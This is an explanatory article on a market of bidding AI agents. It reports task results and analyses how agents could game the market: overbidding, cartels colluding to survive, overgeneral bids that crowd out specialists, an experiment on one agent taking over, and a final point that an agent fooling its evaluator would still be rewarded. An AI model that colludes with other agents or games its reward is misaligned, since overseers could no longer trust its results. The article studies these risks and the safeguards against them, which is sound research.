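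The market also did well on three other tasks. When designing hardware settings, it had an average score for energy use and delay of 39.3, compared with 43.1 for a single agent using the same model (lower is better). On a set of open-ended science problems, its mean accuracy was 8.5%, compared with 1.8% for a system of self-improving agents. On a task to cut data-transfer costs, it averaged 673 over three attempts, while OpenEvolve reached 930.

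### Could the agents game this market?

Qi and colleagues report no gaming in these runs, but they analyse two ways it could happen. In the first, an agent wins control by bidding more than its work is worth. They prove that such an agent eventually goes bankrupt if its bid exceeds its expected income in every situation where it competes.

The other is collusion. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so the cartel can survive as long as it does not lose money to outsiders overall. Selection then acts on the cartel as a group, much as group selection acts on a flock of hens, and rent and bankruptcy may not remove it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a profitable cartel could persist or even become a monopoly.

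Frozen bids give agents a third way to profit at the system's expense. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common, and an agent earns 10 on one and nothing on the other. If it bids 4.5 on both, it makes an average profit of 0.5. But it also outbids a specialist that would earn 4 on the second kind, so the system gets nothing from those tasks. This agent is the equivalent of a strong overgeneral rule in a classifier system.

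The Hayek machine makes this problem easier to avoid because its agents can bid differently in different states. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that each frozen bid averages over the tasks an agent wins. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the highest surviving bid settles close to what the best agent would earn. But the proof applies only to income from a single recurring situation, so it doesn't rule out an agent using profits from one situation to cover losses in another.

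Giving new agents starting money is another risk. In the Hayek machine, parents pay for their offspring, but in Qi and colleagues' design the system can provide the money. A newcomer that bids too much passes some of it to the previous agent, which profits without doing better work. Baum and Durdanovic found that money from outside destroyed cooperation. Rent takes money out of circulation, and restoring wealth after a bankruptcy cancels some of these unearned profits, but no experiment has tested whether these measures are enough.

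To test whether one agent would take over, the researchers added an agent with access to all four financial tools to the population of specialists. Its lineage grew briefly after about 11 tasks but soon shrank to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. Broad abilities did not lead to concentration in this experiment, but it did not include an agent that used profits from one kind of task to win tasks of another kind.

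### Which safeguards are worth their cost?

Conserving money and enforcing ownership have the best experimental support. Both rules take little compute, but clear ownership lets only one agent act at a time, which rules out much parallel work. Small simulations support using clones. Clones at least double the number of bidders, although sharing a network between them limits the extra training.

The evidence that rent helps is weaker. In the hardware task, it helped remove offspring that no longer earned anything, but the researchers did not report a run without it. Raising the rent tenfold lowered mean accuracy in mathematics by 2.1 points. Guaranteeing newcomers a first win ensures that the system tests them, but both Hayek teams found that it disrupted working solutions. A designer can reduce this disruption by replaying failed tasks, as Qi and colleagues do, and by admitting no new agents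 after training.

None of these safeguards corrects a misspecified objective. If B earned its reward of 10 by fooling the evaluator, A would still receive 6 for making that possible, and the market would favour both.
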